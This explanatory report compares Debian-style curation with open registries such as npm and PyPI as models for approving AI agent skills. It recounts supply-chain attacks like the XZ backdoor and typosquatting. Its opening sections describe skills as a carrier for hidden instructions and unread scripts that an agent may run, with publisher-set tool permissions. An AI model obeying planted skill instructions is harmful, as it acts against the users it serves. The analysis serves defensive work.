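# Linux distributions and open package registries as models for approving agent skills

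## What is an agent skill, and what does it mean to approve one?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with small programs, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. An AI agent is software in which a language model reads files, runs commands and uses other tools on someone's behalf. A skill might contain a company's procedure for expense claims or the steps for filling in a PDF form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the format, described it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and released it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Agents that now read these folders include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI (GitHub, 2026).

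Many authors share their skills publicly, so a person who installs one often takes in a stranger's instructions and code. Software users have faced this problem for decades, and two ways of handling it have lasted. In a Linux distribution such as Debian, members called maintainers assemble a complete operating system from tens of thousands of separately written programs. They decide which programs to include and when new versions reach users. In an open registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, anyone with an account can publish, and new versions are normally available at once.

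### Inside a skill folder

The only compulsory file in a skill is SKILL.md. An invented skill for expense claims could consist of that file, a list of spending categories and one script:

```
receipt-table/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/categories.md
└── scripts/extract.py
```

Its SKILL.md might read:

```
---
name: receipt-table
description: Turns PDF receipts into an expense table. Use when
  the user has receipts to file or a claim to prepare.
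allowed-tools: Bash(python:*) Read
---
1. If pdfplumber is missing, run `pip install pdfplumber`.
2. Run `python scripts/extract.py` on the folder of receipts.
3. Sort each line by the rules in references/categories.md.
4. Show the user the table before saving it.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard's reference document, requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. When a session starts, the agent's software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's input, using about 100 tokens for each skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The publisher's description of receipt-table is therefore in the model's input even if nobody ever files a receipt. The numbered steps load only when the model or the user invokes the skill, and categories.md loads only when the work reaches step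 3. According to Anthropic, the steps then stay in the conversation for the rest of the session in Claude Code.

An agent can run a script such as extract.py without reading it. Anthropic gives this as an advantage in its own PDF skill, where Claude runs a Python script that lists a form's fields without loading the script or the PDF into its context. This saves tokens and gives the same result every time. But the model may never have seen the code it runs, and a person who checks only SKILL.md has not seen it either.

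The allowed-tools line lists tools that the agent may use without asking. In the example it covers any command that begins with "python", not just the one script. The publisher writes this line, and so can exempt the skill from the user's usual prompts. The Agent Skills specification marks the field as experimental and warns that support varies between agents. In Claude Code the permission ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions remain.

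Step 1 fetches a package from PyPI, outside the folder. Because the line gives no version number, the installer takes the newest version it finds, so two people who install the same skill a month apart may run different code. Since "pip" is not on the allowed list, an agent that asks before running commands would ask here, and the user would have to judge a package she may never have heard of.

In Claude Code, a skill's body can also contain a command that the software runs before the model reads the instructions, replacing the command with its output. The example in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* uses this to insert a list of the user's latest code changes.

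### Packaging terms

A package is a bundle of software in a standard form, with a name and a version number. A package manager is a program that fetches and installs packages; pip, in the example, is one for Python. A registry is a service that stores packages and provides them by name. If a program needs another package to run, that package is its dependency. Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, which the package manager also fetches.

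Linux users use "repository" to mean a distribution's collection of packages, while programmers usually mean a project's folder in git, a system that records changes to files. Each recorded state of the folder is a commit. A branch is a line of commits that grows as work continues, and a tag is a label, such as v1.2.0, that somebody attaches to one commit.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. Git identifies commits by hashes, which programmers call SHAs after the family of algorithms. Pinning means recording the exact version, and ideally its hash, so that later installations get the same files.

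Similar tools are starting to appear for skills. The gh skill command, which GitHub launched in April 2026, can search for, install, update and publish skills, and can pin them to a tag or a commit. Many of the places where people look for skills are skill indexes, which link to folders in other people's git repositories and hold no files themselves.

### From author to running agent

A skill passes through several stages between its author's computer and an agent that acts on it, and someone could make a decision at each stage.

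| Stage | What happens | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The author puts a version where others can fetch it | The publisher; a registry that checks what arrives |
| Listing | A registry or index shows the skill under a name | Whoever runs the catalogue; a curator who admits entries |
| Selection | Someone picks this skill over its rivals | The user; the employer; an agent that can search for itself |
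| Installation | Software copies the folder to where the agent looks | The user; an administrator, for a whole organisation |
| Loading | The instructions enter the model's input and scripts may run | The model; the user; a setting that blocks either |
| Update | A new copy replaces the old one | The publisher, by releasing; the user, by accepting or pinning |
| Withdrawal | A version or listing disappears, or someone deletes a copy | Registry, curator or publisher; employer or user for installed copies |

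Few of these possible decisions happen by default. When someone publishes a skill, GitHub's command checks that it follows the format. The command also checks the repository's security settings, such as scanning for leaked passwords, but does not require them. GitHub says that it does not verify skills, that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts, and that users should inspect them first. A skill is "valid" if its metadata is in the right format. The software that loads skills checks little more. Agent Skills' developer guide, *adding skills support*, advises loading a skill whose name breaks the rules and logging a warning, and skipping a skill only if it has no description or the software cannot read its metadata.

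A skill can be installed without anyone choosing it. Agents commonly look for skills inside the project they are working on, so a programmer who copies a public project to her machine gets its skills too. Agent Skills suggests that developers consider loading such skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Employers have more control at this stage, since an administrator can deploy a set of skills to everyone in an organisation.

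Loading has no close counterpart in ordinary packaging. Most agents let the model choose which skill to load by comparing the task with the skill descriptions in its input. The user can also start a skill by typing its name. In Claude Code, a line in a skill's metadata can reserve it for the user, which Anthropic recommends for work with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. Claude Code then blocks the model's attempts to load that skill. An agent's developers can also make the agent ask for the user's consent before loading a skill.

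A skill can change after it is installed. GitHub's update command compares the fingerprint of the installed folder with the one online, so it detects changed files even when the version number is the same. It skips pinned skills and normally prompts the user before replacing others, but one option updates them without a prompt. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates as a benefit of marketplaces, which are catalogues of plugins. Plugins are bundles that can include skills. Claude Code also monitors its skill folders, so an edit to a SKILL.md file on the user's disk takes effect during a session. Removing a skill from an index does not remove installed copies.

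### Publishing and distribution

The table treats publishing as one event, but Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, separates it into publishing and distribution. Publishing is sending a release to the central index, and distribution begins when the index starts serving that release to the public. He sees no special reason for the two to coincide and attributes their coupling to the way programming language indexes happened to develop.

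In Debian, an upload normally waits two to ten days before it can enter even the "testing" collection. On npm or PyPI, the index updates within seconds, and by default any installer whose version constraints allow it will pick the new version on its next run, as *language registries are unstable by default* (2026) points out. A delay before installers pick up a new version gives scanners time to examine the finished package and gives a maintainer whose password was stolen time to notice a release she never made.

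Brockmeier (2026) reported the argument in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* for the Linux news site LWN. Readers there objected that a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and that attackers could use any fast lane for fixes too. William Woodruff, who had championed delays on the installer's side, agreed with Paterson that instant distribution is a problem, and added that it is hard to take away once publishers see it as normal.

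Different people can also be responsible for the two events. DeVault (2019), in *Developers shouldn't distribute their own software*, urged programmers to put an archive of their source code on a web page and leave everything else to the distributions. On an open registry, one account holder does both. Since May 2026, npm has let a release wait in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). An automated build can queue a release without that proof. This separates the two events in time, but the approver still belongs to the project that wrote the code.

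With skills the two events are often the same, because publishing can mean no more than saving a change to a public git repository. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if a user names no version, the command takes the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the newest state of the main branch. In a repository without tags, every change the publisher saves to that branch is therefore available to the next person who installs. A catalogue can separate the two events again by pointing to one commit, as Anthropic's community marketplace does for each plugin that has passed its automated screening, according to Anthropic's *discover plugins*. Later commits then reach users only when the catalogue entry changes.

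Paterson wants a deliberate gap between publication and distribution for skills as well, arguing that "markdown is now an executable file format" (markdown is the plain-text notation used in SKILL.md). He is building a public store where agents leave one another instructions, and he plans two reviews during that gap. Moderators would look for attacks, and each agent's owner would check what the agent was about to upload for secrets such as passwords.

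### What an approval covers

Approval here means deciding that a skill or package may move to the next stage towards use. A person can decide case by case or set a rule, such as "install nothing younger than a week". Either way, how much an approval covers depends on the object it applies to.

Suppose an employer approves receipt-table by name, but two folders share that name. Agent Skills describes a universal convention that a project's skill overrides the user's skill of the same name. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the user's skill overrides the project's, and the organisation's skill overrides both. Two agents could therefore load different folders under the same approved name.

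Approving a publisher covers everything its account releases, including anything an attacker releases after taking it over. Approving version v1.2.0 is narrower, but a git tag is only a label, and whoever controls the repository can ordinarily point it at different contents. GitHub offers releases that nobody, including administrators, can alter after publication, but publishers have to turn this feature on.

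The narrowest approval is of exact bytes, identified by commit or hash. It guarantees that the folder is the one somebody approved, though not that the approver read it carefully. It also covers nothing outside the folder. A hash of receipt-table covers the words "pip install pdfplumber" but not the package PyPI will send, and no hash covers the web pages that a skill's instructions tell the agent to read. Anthropic's advice on auditing a skill from a less trusted source emphasizes checking code dependencies and any instructions to connect to outside sites.

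In a Linux distribution, someone who is usually not the author approves a program before users see it, and each new version must meet set conditions before it reaches them. In an open registry, the publisher alone decides when to release a version, and any further approval is left to the people who install it. Skills add another stage, when a model loads the instructions and acts on them, perhaps with nobody watching. The question is who should approve a skill, at which of these stages, and whether the approval should apply to a name, a publisher, a version or the exact bytes.

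## How does a Linux distribution decide what to ship?

Debian keeps its packages in three main collections. New versions go to "unstable", which Debian's developers and some enthusiasts use. After a few days without a serious problem, they move to "testing", the draft of the next release. About every two years, Debian stops taking new versions into testing, fixes what it can, and publishes the result as "stable", which is meant for ordinary users and servers.

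Suppose a volunteer who is not yet a member of Debian wants it to include someone else's program, pdftally (a made-up example), which adds up figures in PDF files. Debian contributors call the original author, or the project that publishes the original code, "upstream".

### Who may upload

Under the procedure in *Managing Packages*, a chapter of Debian's handbook for developers, a volunteer who wants to add a program first announces her plan in a report that gives the program's description, licence and download address. She sends a copy to the main developers' mailing list, where somebody may comment or tell her that the work is already under way.

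Debian accepts a package upload only if it is signed with a key on one of two lists, one for Debian Developers and one for Debian Maintainers, which are both formal ranks. The digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A packager whose key is on neither list needs a sponsor, a Developer who examines the package, gives feedback and then uploads it under his own signature. Debian still records the packager as the package's maintainer.

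After some sponsored work, a contributor can apply to become a Debian Maintainer, a rank that Debian created in 2007. At least one Debian Developer must sign her key and vouch for her publicly, saying what she has done to earn trust. The application then stays open for four days so that others can object. As a Maintainer, she can upload only the packages that a Developer has named for her, and she loses the rank if she uploads nothing during a whole release cycle.

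An applicant to become a full Debian Developer with upload rights should have maintained packages for at least six months. She also needs an existing Developer as an advocate, and goes through a long process with an application manager before Debian's account managers make the final decision. A member should normally meet her in person to check her identity and sign her key. The reason, according to Debian's *Applying to Become a Member*, is that more than 1,000 people work on the project, important places rely on its systems, and it has to be careful about being compromised.

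After this slow entry, an uploading Developer can upload any package in the archive, including other people's. A thief with one Developer's key could therefore sign an update to any of Debian's tens of thousands of packages, while a stolen account on an open registry normally gives access only to that publisher's own. This broad access also lets Developers repair each other's packages when somebody is away. The handbook suggests putting such uploads in a delayed queue for up to 15 days, so that the regular maintainer has time to stop them. The uploader chooses the delay, so it protects against a colleague's mistake but not against a thief.

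### The queue for new packages

The first upload of pdftally goes into a queue called NEW, where a person must approve it. The upload must contain both the source code and the compiled program so that reviewers can inspect them. Since the start of 2026, the reviewers have had their own group, the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team. Previously, the archive's administrators, known as the FTP Masters, did the reviewing along with their other duties. DFSG stands for the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which the project uses to judge whether a licence leaves users free to copy and change a program.

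Debian's checklist for reviewers, last changed in 2013, gives three aims in order of priority: keeping the archive legal, keeping package names sensible, and reducing the number of bugs. Most of its lines concern licences, copyright notices, names, dependencies and the placing of files. Security takes up half a line, on whether the package is buggy or a threat. The published reasons for rejection have a similar balance, and there Debian says that reviewers "don't test packages", although they note problems that jump out at them. According to Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*, the maintainer, not the team, is responsible for making sure that a package has no release-critical bugs.

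Ubuntu, which is built largely from Debian's packages, also has a queue for manual review. Ubuntu's *NEW review* lists the main functions as managing package names, checking licences, and putting each package in the part of the archive that its licence requires.

Some licence rules help security by accident. Reviewers reject a package that contains compressed JavaScript or other generated files without the source they were generated from. The rule exists because users cannot exercise their right to change code if they cannot sensibly edit it, but it also makes unreadable code harder to include.

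New Debian packages can wait a long time for review. Debian's *ftpmaster handout* (2025), a set of slides on the old team's work, attributes the delays to manual review of every file, legal uncertainty about export laws, and the use of a single machine for all processing. The slides report more concern about unpredictable waits than about slow ones. LWN (2026) reported that the new team's immediate goal was to "get the queue down", and that it eventually wants all Developers to be able to share the reviewing. In Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team describes its role as enabling packages to enter, not keeping them out. It promises to cite a specific rule for every rejection, leave public notes on stalled packages, and try to answer within two weeks when an uploader asks about progress.

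Once the team has accepted pdftally, later versions enter unstable automatically. They return to the manual queue only if the maintainer adds another installable package to the same source. So a second person at Debian routinely looks through the first version, but the approval carries over to whatever the maintainer uploads next under that name.

### From unstable to testing

Twice a day a program called britney works out which versions may move from unstable to testing. Debian sets these conditions:

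- The version has been in unstable for 10, 5 or 2 days.
- It has no release-critical bug that the version already in testing lacks.
- Debian has compiled it for every type of processor that it supported before in unstable.
- The packages it depends on are in testing or can move at the same time.
- Its arrival does not break anything already in testing.

The uploader sets the waiting time by declaring how urgent the version is. An older Debian release schedule lists two days for high urgency, five for medium and ten for low. Members of the release team can override the urgency, block a package or force one through.

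Nobody has to approve an ordinary move. The wait is useful only if someone who runs unstable reports a problem as release-critical before the time is up. If nobody reports anything, britney treats the package as sound.

Britney also considers automatic tests, including tests in other packages that depend on the new version. As Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026), since May 2026 it has also checked whether builds are reproducible, meaning that somebody else can compile the same source and get exactly the same file. It blocks new packages that fail this check and new versions that fail it when earlier versions passed. The change was possible because most packages already complied. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* puts the share at over 98 percent on all types of processor. Britney also accepts compiled files only from Debian's own build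 machines. Together these rules make it hard to tamper with a program while it is being compiled, but they don't protect against malicious source code.

The conditions tighten as a release approaches. Before releasing Debian 13 in August 2025, Debian raised the minimum wait for new versions to 10 days, then to 20, and finally let versions move only after the release team unblocked them.

Fedora, a community distribution sponsored by the company Red Hat, uses votes to help decide which updates to ship. Updates to a released version normally go first to a testing repository. Volunteers install them and record a positive or negative result, and an update can go to all users once it has enough positive votes or has waited for a set period, commonly a week. A positive vote usually means that the program worked on the volunteer's computer, and doesn't imply that the volunteer read the code.

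### Stable releases and urgent fixes

After Debian publishes a stable release, the programs in it hardly change. Suppose pdftally gives wrong totals and the maintainer wants to correct it in stable. Under the rules in Debian's handbook, the bug should be of "important" severity or worse, unstable must already have the fix, and the change must be minimal. She sends the stable release managers a line-by-line comparison of the old and new source. If they agree, the correction reaches users in the next point release (a periodic batch of updates), or sooner if urgent. The managers therefore see the actual changes, whereas only the maintainer has to look at them when a new version enters unstable.

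Debian's security fixes go through a separate archive, security.debian.org. The security team prefers to have a package's regular maintainer prepare the fix for its approval, but prepares one itself if the maintainer cannot. Junior members, called assistants, may write a complete advisory, but a full member must review and release it. The team often backports the fix, which means taking only the repair from a newer upstream version and fitting it into the older one. According to Debian's security manual, users of stable then get the repair without months of unrelated new code. They also get an advisory that describes the problem.

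One objection LWN readers raised to delays is that attackers could use any fast lane meant for urgent fixes. Debian has one, but Developers need the security team's permission to upload to it. Unstable and testing have no officially guaranteed equivalent. Fixes for testing normally come through unstable, and Debian warns that they take at least two days and sometimes longer.

Apt, Debian's package manager, relies on a signature made with the archive's key, not the maintainer's. Debian publishes indexes that list a hash of every package, and signs a top-level file that lists hashes of the indexes. On the user's computer, apt checks that signature, then uses the hashes to check the index and the downloaded package. A server that holds a copy of the archive therefore cannot alter a package without apt detecting the change.

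The signature proves that a package came from Debian's archive, but an attacker who controlled the archive or the systems behind it could get a malicious package signed. In 2025 the security company Fenrisk described flaws that could allow this kind of attack in Pagure, where Fedora kept its packaging files, and in Open Build Service, which openSUSE uses to build its packages.

### How much code does anyone read?

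When upstream releases a new version of pdftally, the handbook recommends that the maintainer inspect all the changes from the old source "if possible". If there is too much to read, she can look at a summary of which files changed and watch for anything suspicious, such as unexpected network use or unexplained binary files. Nobody else has to confirm that she did this before the new version enters unstable.

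In *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) asked maintainers what their distributions do beyond this. They interviewed seven people from five distributions: two each from Debian and Arch, and one each from Alpine, Ubuntu and Wolfi. The researchers chose Wolfi because it scanned for malware, which was unusual. Three of them had ties to Chainguard, the company behind Wolfi.

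Most of the interviewees mentioned reproducible builds and signed packages as existing defences, but said that signing only partly protects against somebody determined to insert malware. Only Wolfi actively scanned packages. Its tool, Malcontent, compares each new version's warnings with the previous version's, and a new warning of high or critical severity holds up the update until somebody judges it harmless. The other maintainers were generally sceptical of scanning because commercial tools are expensive and somebody would have to deal with the alerts. Several thought the slowness of distributions was itself a protection, since staged releases give people time to look.

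The researchers then tested six tools. Malcontent, OSS-Detect-Backdoor (ODB) and Packj search for suspicious patterns in several programming languages, and Bandit4Mal does the same for Python only. VirusTotal is an online service that passes a file to nearly 90 commercial scanners. Capslock lists what a program written in Go can do, such as use the network.

For the tests they built six sets of malicious samples. Two used 30 real malicious packages from PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry RubyGems, once as source code and once as compiled Linux packages. Two more contained harmless Wolfi programs into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, again in both forms. The fifth held ten complete pieces of Linux malware that they had packaged. For comparison they ran the tools on Wolfi's ordinary programs, which they assumed to be harmless. They counted any sample with at least one alert as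 flagged.

| What the tools scanned | VirusTotal | Malcontent | ODB | Packj | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source code** | | | | | |
| Real past malware | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 18 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| Inserted malware | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 26 of 27 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 3% | 50% | 59% | 67% | 32% |
| **Compiled packages** | | | | | |
| Real past malware | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 24 of 25 | – | – |
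| Inserted malware | 9 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 20 of 28 | – | – |
| Complete Linux malware | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Harmless packages flagged | 0.7% | 20% | 45% | – | – |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. The totals vary because some tools could not process every sample.

ODB found nearly all the malicious source code, but it also flagged most of the harmless projects, so its alerts are weak evidence of malware. VirusTotal was the most dependable overall, but it missed 21 of the 30 compiled packages with inserted malware. If a distribution scanned 20,000 harmless packages once and the false-alarm rates held, VirusTotal would flag about 140 of them and Malcontent about 4,000. Vu and colleagues cite earlier work in which package registry administrators said they could accept false alarms on fewer than 0.01 percent of packages, or fewer than two in 20,000.

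The sixth set came closest to the way Wolfi uses Malcontent. The researchers took five successive versions of each of ten Go programs and put malware into the middle one. They compared the alerts for each version with those for the version before it. Malcontent detected 4 of the 10 insertions and raised 8 false alarms on the 30 other comparisons. Capslock detected 6 and raised 12 false alarms. Capslock also produced far more to read, with 853 separate alerts to Malcontent's 21.

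These test sets are small, and the researchers made much of the malware themselves by inserting simple code into existing programs. They manually checked only a sample of the alerts on supposedly harmless programs. Treating a single alert as a finding of malware also makes the noisier tools look worse than they might after some adjustment. Still, the maintainers who doubted that scanning was worth the work had reason to.

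### The XZ Utils backdoor

The interviewees all described the 2024 attack on XZ Utils as a turning point. Nearly every Linux system includes XZ Utils, a library that other programs use to compress files. An account called JiaT75, under the name Jia Tan, first contributed in 2021 and later became a maintainer of the project, which was short of help.

Versions 5.6.0 (24 February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March) of the XZ compression library contained a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in binary test files, which are normal for a compression library. A script that unpacked it during compilation was in the release archives that distributions download, but not in the project's public git repository. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins. Sshd does not need XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some others had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts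 services, and this change made sshd load XZ. On an affected computer, whoever held the attacker's secret key could run commands without logging in.

The releases spread quickly through the distribution branches that take new versions. They reached Debian unstable and testing, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 pre-release, openSUSE's rolling edition (Tumbleweed), and, in Ubuntu, only the staging area for version 24.04. They never reached Debian stable, the released versions of Ubuntu, or Red Hat Enterprise Linux. On 25 March, somebody using the name Hans Jansen asked Debian to move to 5.6.1, and it soon did.

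Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring performance on Debian unstable. Logins through sshd were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced this to the XZ library and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of XZ 5.6.0. Debian went back to the older code.

Debian's review steps did not stop the XZ attack. XZ was already in Debian, so its updates did not go through the manual queue, and no maintainer who brought in the new versions spotted the attack. Vetting Debian's own members could not stop it either, because Jia Tan was an upstream maintainer and did not need a Debian account. The waiting period for testing also failed, because nobody had reported a release-critical bug and the package met the conditions after a few days.

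A much longer delay protected stable users, because Debian adds no new upstream versions to stable between releases. Its next release was more than sixteen months away, which left plenty of time for somebody to find the problem. Other distributions had much less time. Fedora 40 came out on 23 April and Ubuntu 24.04 on 25 April, both less than four weeks after Freund's message. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, postponed its beta by a week to rebuild the packages. Vu and colleagues similarly argue that many users could have been affected if the malicious versions had gone undiscovered for longer and entered stable branches.

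Freund found the backdoor partly by luck, since it might have lasted much longer if it had not slowed logins. But by design, new code reaches people like him before it reaches banks and hospitals. Debian's handbook calls the users of unstable the "first line of testers", and they are more likely than most to investigate a slow login. Like cooldowns, this arrangement depends on some people taking the risk of running new versions early.

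Debian's 2026 reproducibility rule would probably not have stopped this attack. The malicious instructions were in the source archive Debian built its package from, so a second build from that archive should produce the same backdoor. Several of the interviewees wanted packages to be built from sources that are easy to read and check, which comes closer to addressing the weakness the attacker used. The interviewees were all hostile to identity checks as a defence, doubting that they would work or that their communities would accept them.

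### Arch runs both models

Arch Linux has official repositories, where a limited group of package maintainers decides what to include and signs the packages. It is a rolling release, meaning that it has no frozen stable version and new package versions usually go to everybody after a short time in a testing repository. The maintainers' approval did not stop either malicious version of XZ, and both reached ordinary users. Those users escaped the known attack because Arch had not modified sshd as Debian and Fedora had, and because the backdoor activated only in builds of Debian-style packages or RPM packages, the format Fedora uses.

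The same community runs the Arch User Repository (AUR), where anyone with an account can publish immediately. The AUR holds build scripts, text files that tell the user's computer how to fetch, compile and install a program. Arch warns users that they install from the AUR at their own risk and should read the script first. Popular helper programs find and run the scripts almost as easily as the official package manager installs a package, so users can easily skip reading them.

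On 16 July 2025 one account uploaded three packages with names such as firefox-patch-bin and librewolf-fix-bin, which looked like repaired versions of web browsers. The packages fetched a script that installed a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. Arch removed the packages about two days later and advised anyone who had installed them to check for signs of compromise.

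In 2018, somebody took over an abandoned AUR package for the Acrobat PDF reader and added malicious code. Debian also lets people adopt abandoned packages without asking permission, but a new maintainer needs upload rights or a sponsor, while the AUR requires only an account.

An Arch maintainer can move a popular package from the open Arch User Repository (AUR) into the curated official repositories, and then becomes responsible for it. The decision therefore rests with the person who will have to look after the package. Most AUR packages never make this move, and users who install them have to do the checking that a maintainer would otherwise do.

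### What curation costs

A distribution can carry only what its members are willing to look after. Debian 13 has just under 70,000 packages, while npm alone has millions. Many npm packages are trivial or abandoned, so these counts are not a fair measure of useful software, but a programmer who needs an obscure library will often find it only in the registry. Debian's version of a library may also be too old, because a stable release keeps roughly the versions that were current when it froze, and users may stay on it for two years or more. Debian offers some newer versions in a separate backports archive, but normally only after they have reached Debian's testing distribution.

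Curation also takes volunteers' time, and Debian says it is hard to find developers who can give enough. Some stop without telling anybody, and Tille (2026) devoted a section to them in *Bits from the DPL*, his monthly message as Debian's project leader. If a maintainer seems to have neglected a package, another volunteer can ask to take it over, but must wait 21 days for objections and then put the new version in the delayed queue for at least seven more. These rules protect maintainers who are only busy or ill, but the package may go without updates in the meantime.

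Distributions also change the programs they ship, and the author's tests do not cover those changes. One such change, to sshd, opened the way for the XZ backdoor. Debian made a worse one in 2006, when a maintainer removed some lines from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because a checking tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for new keys. Nobody noticed the error until May 2008, and in the meantime Debian and Ubuntu generated keys from a range so small that an attacker could try them all.

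## How does an open package registry work, and how is it attacked?

Debian users get a new program only after a member of Debian has packaged or sponsored it. An open registry doesn't require this step. For example, the author of pdftally, the invented PDF program, could publish it on PyPI herself.

### One release, step by step

She creates an account with an email address and two-factor authentication, which publishers have needed since the beginning of 2024, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nobody has to vouch for her or check who she is. She packs the program into an archive and uploads it with one command. The command can use an API token, a long secret string, in place of her password. If no other project has the name pdftally, the upload gives it to her. RedMonk's *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (2026) describes names on such registries as "first come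 first served".

The registry's software checks that the token is valid, that the account controls the name, that the archive has the right format and that the project hasn't used the version number before. The upload takes seconds and needs no reviewer. Even after npm removes a package, nobody can use the same name and version number again, according to GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021). A registry's version number is therefore more reliable than a git tag, which can be moved to a different commit.

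Authors of other programs can now list pdftally as a dependency, usually with a range of acceptable versions. In npm's notation, ^1.14.0 accepts any version from 1.14.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Unless the project has a record of the versions chosen earlier, the package manager normally picks the newest version in the range, and does the same for the dependencies of dependencies. Build servers, which rebuild and test a program whenever its code changes, may do this many times a day with nobody watching.

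Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it. Many projects update axios automatically, and those that accepted the new versions downloaded a remote access trojan during installation (Microsoft, 2026).

A lockfile prevents unexpected changes by pinning every dependency until somebody updates the file. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a proper lockfile, because it records package names and version numbers but not hashes.

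An npm package can also specify scripts that run on the user's computer during installation, for example to compile part of the program. In *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm's operators judged that the usefulness of these scripts outweighed the danger. Users can disable them, but malicious code in the package can still act when somebody runs the program.

Python packages can also run code through a small file that Python processes every time it starts. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, that included such a file. The code could steal passwords and keys even if the user never opened the toolkit, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

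### What the registry vouches for

When somebody installs pdftally 1.3.0, PyPI can confirm that the file came from an account or an automated build with permission to publish under that name. The installer can also check the file's hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since the upload. But PyPI does not vouch for the code itself, and npm likewise wrote that it "cannot guarantee that packages available on the registry are safe".

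Provenance is verifiable evidence of the source and build process behind a file, but it does not prove that the file is safe. In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code-generating tool, and all ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). This can happen when attackers take over a project's automated builds, as RedMonk reports they did in the wider campaign, because the evidence then correctly names a build process that they control.

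A package may also contain nothing harmful at first. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes packages that fetch a script or settings file from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that file months later and make every installed copy malicious without a new release. Other attackers split an attack across several packages. One holds encrypted data, another can decrypt it, and a third, often published later, fetches and runs the result. A scanner that examines each package separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

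npm once argued that it could not detect malicious packages at publication because the task is equivalent to the halting problem, a question that no program can answer correctly in every case. That rules out a perfect scanner, but an imperfect one can still catch a good deal, and npm was already supporting work on one.

### Why anyone can publish

npm considered reviewing packages by hand, as mobile app stores do, and called the work "prohibitively expensive". It relies on users to report suspicious packages and removes them afterwards.

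PyPI's growth supports npm's point about the labor that review would require. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so every three months it adds as many projects as Debian 13 has packages. Spending half an hour on each new project would take about 47 reviewers working eight hours a day, weekends included. That estimate leaves out updates to existing projects.

Open publishing also attracts junk. In one "token-farming" campaign, people published worthless npm packages to collect cryptocurrency rewards. AWS identified more than 150,000 of these malicious packages, more than twice the number of packages in Debian 13.

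In *No one owes you supply-chain security*, the blogger purplesyringa defends crates.io, the registry for the Rust programming language. Volunteers do most of the work on Rust, and the foundation that supports it paid only four software engineers in 2024, not counting grants. purplesyringa argues that it is unreasonable to expect a large registry with so few staff to be as secure as Ubuntu's small, funded and pre-reviewed collection, and that whoever uses a package is responsible for auditing it. The staffing argument is weaker for npm, which belongs to GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary.

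A reader of Brockmeier's article on cooldowns argued the opposite. Users outnumber developers, and developers outnumber the people who run registries, so a policy takes the least work if the registry applies it once for everybody. If each user had to decide, thousands of people would have to repeat the same work, and many would skip it because a project can easily have hundreds of dependencies.

Speed is another reason for open publishing. An author who finds a serious bug can offer a fix to every user within minutes. One LWN reader described a developer who adds a feature to a small library because another of her projects needs it. A compulsory wait would stop her from using the published version right away. The delays would add up if three or four packages each needed the one before, so a three-day wait per package would hold up a chain of four for twelve days. Another reader suggested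 serving a new version immediately to anyone who asks for it by number and holding it back only from automatic updates.

An open registry also does not have to make its packages work together. Debian normally has one version of each library in a collection, but npm and PyPI keep old versions available, and each project chooses its own combination. A release never has to wait for other projects to be ready for it. But nobody has tested most combinations, and each project must decide when to change its lockfile.

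Keeping old versions became more important after 2016, when left-pad's developer deleted the tiny but popular library from npm and broke other people's builds. As purplesyringa notes, npm could fix the problem quickly because it stored the files centrally.

### Lookalike names

Typosquatting relies on users mistyping a package's name. On 19 July 2017 a user called hacktask published a set of npm packages with names close to popular ones. One was crossenv, which resembled cross-env, a tool for setting environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include passwords. Crossenv sent these variables to a server under hacktask's name. A user reported it on Twitter 13 days later, on 1 August, and npm eventually removed about 40 packages.

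npm counted 679 downloads of crossenv up to 31 July but estimated that at most 50 were real installations. Mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry, download any new release 30 to 40 times. Hacktask had published 16 versions, so mirrors alone could account for 480 to 640 of the downloads.

People often propose adding the publisher's name to package names, but users would have to remember those longer names too. Purplesyringa asks readers to pick the false address from three GitHub addresses for well-known Rust libraries. It is "itertools/itertools", since the real project is at "rust-itertools/itertools".

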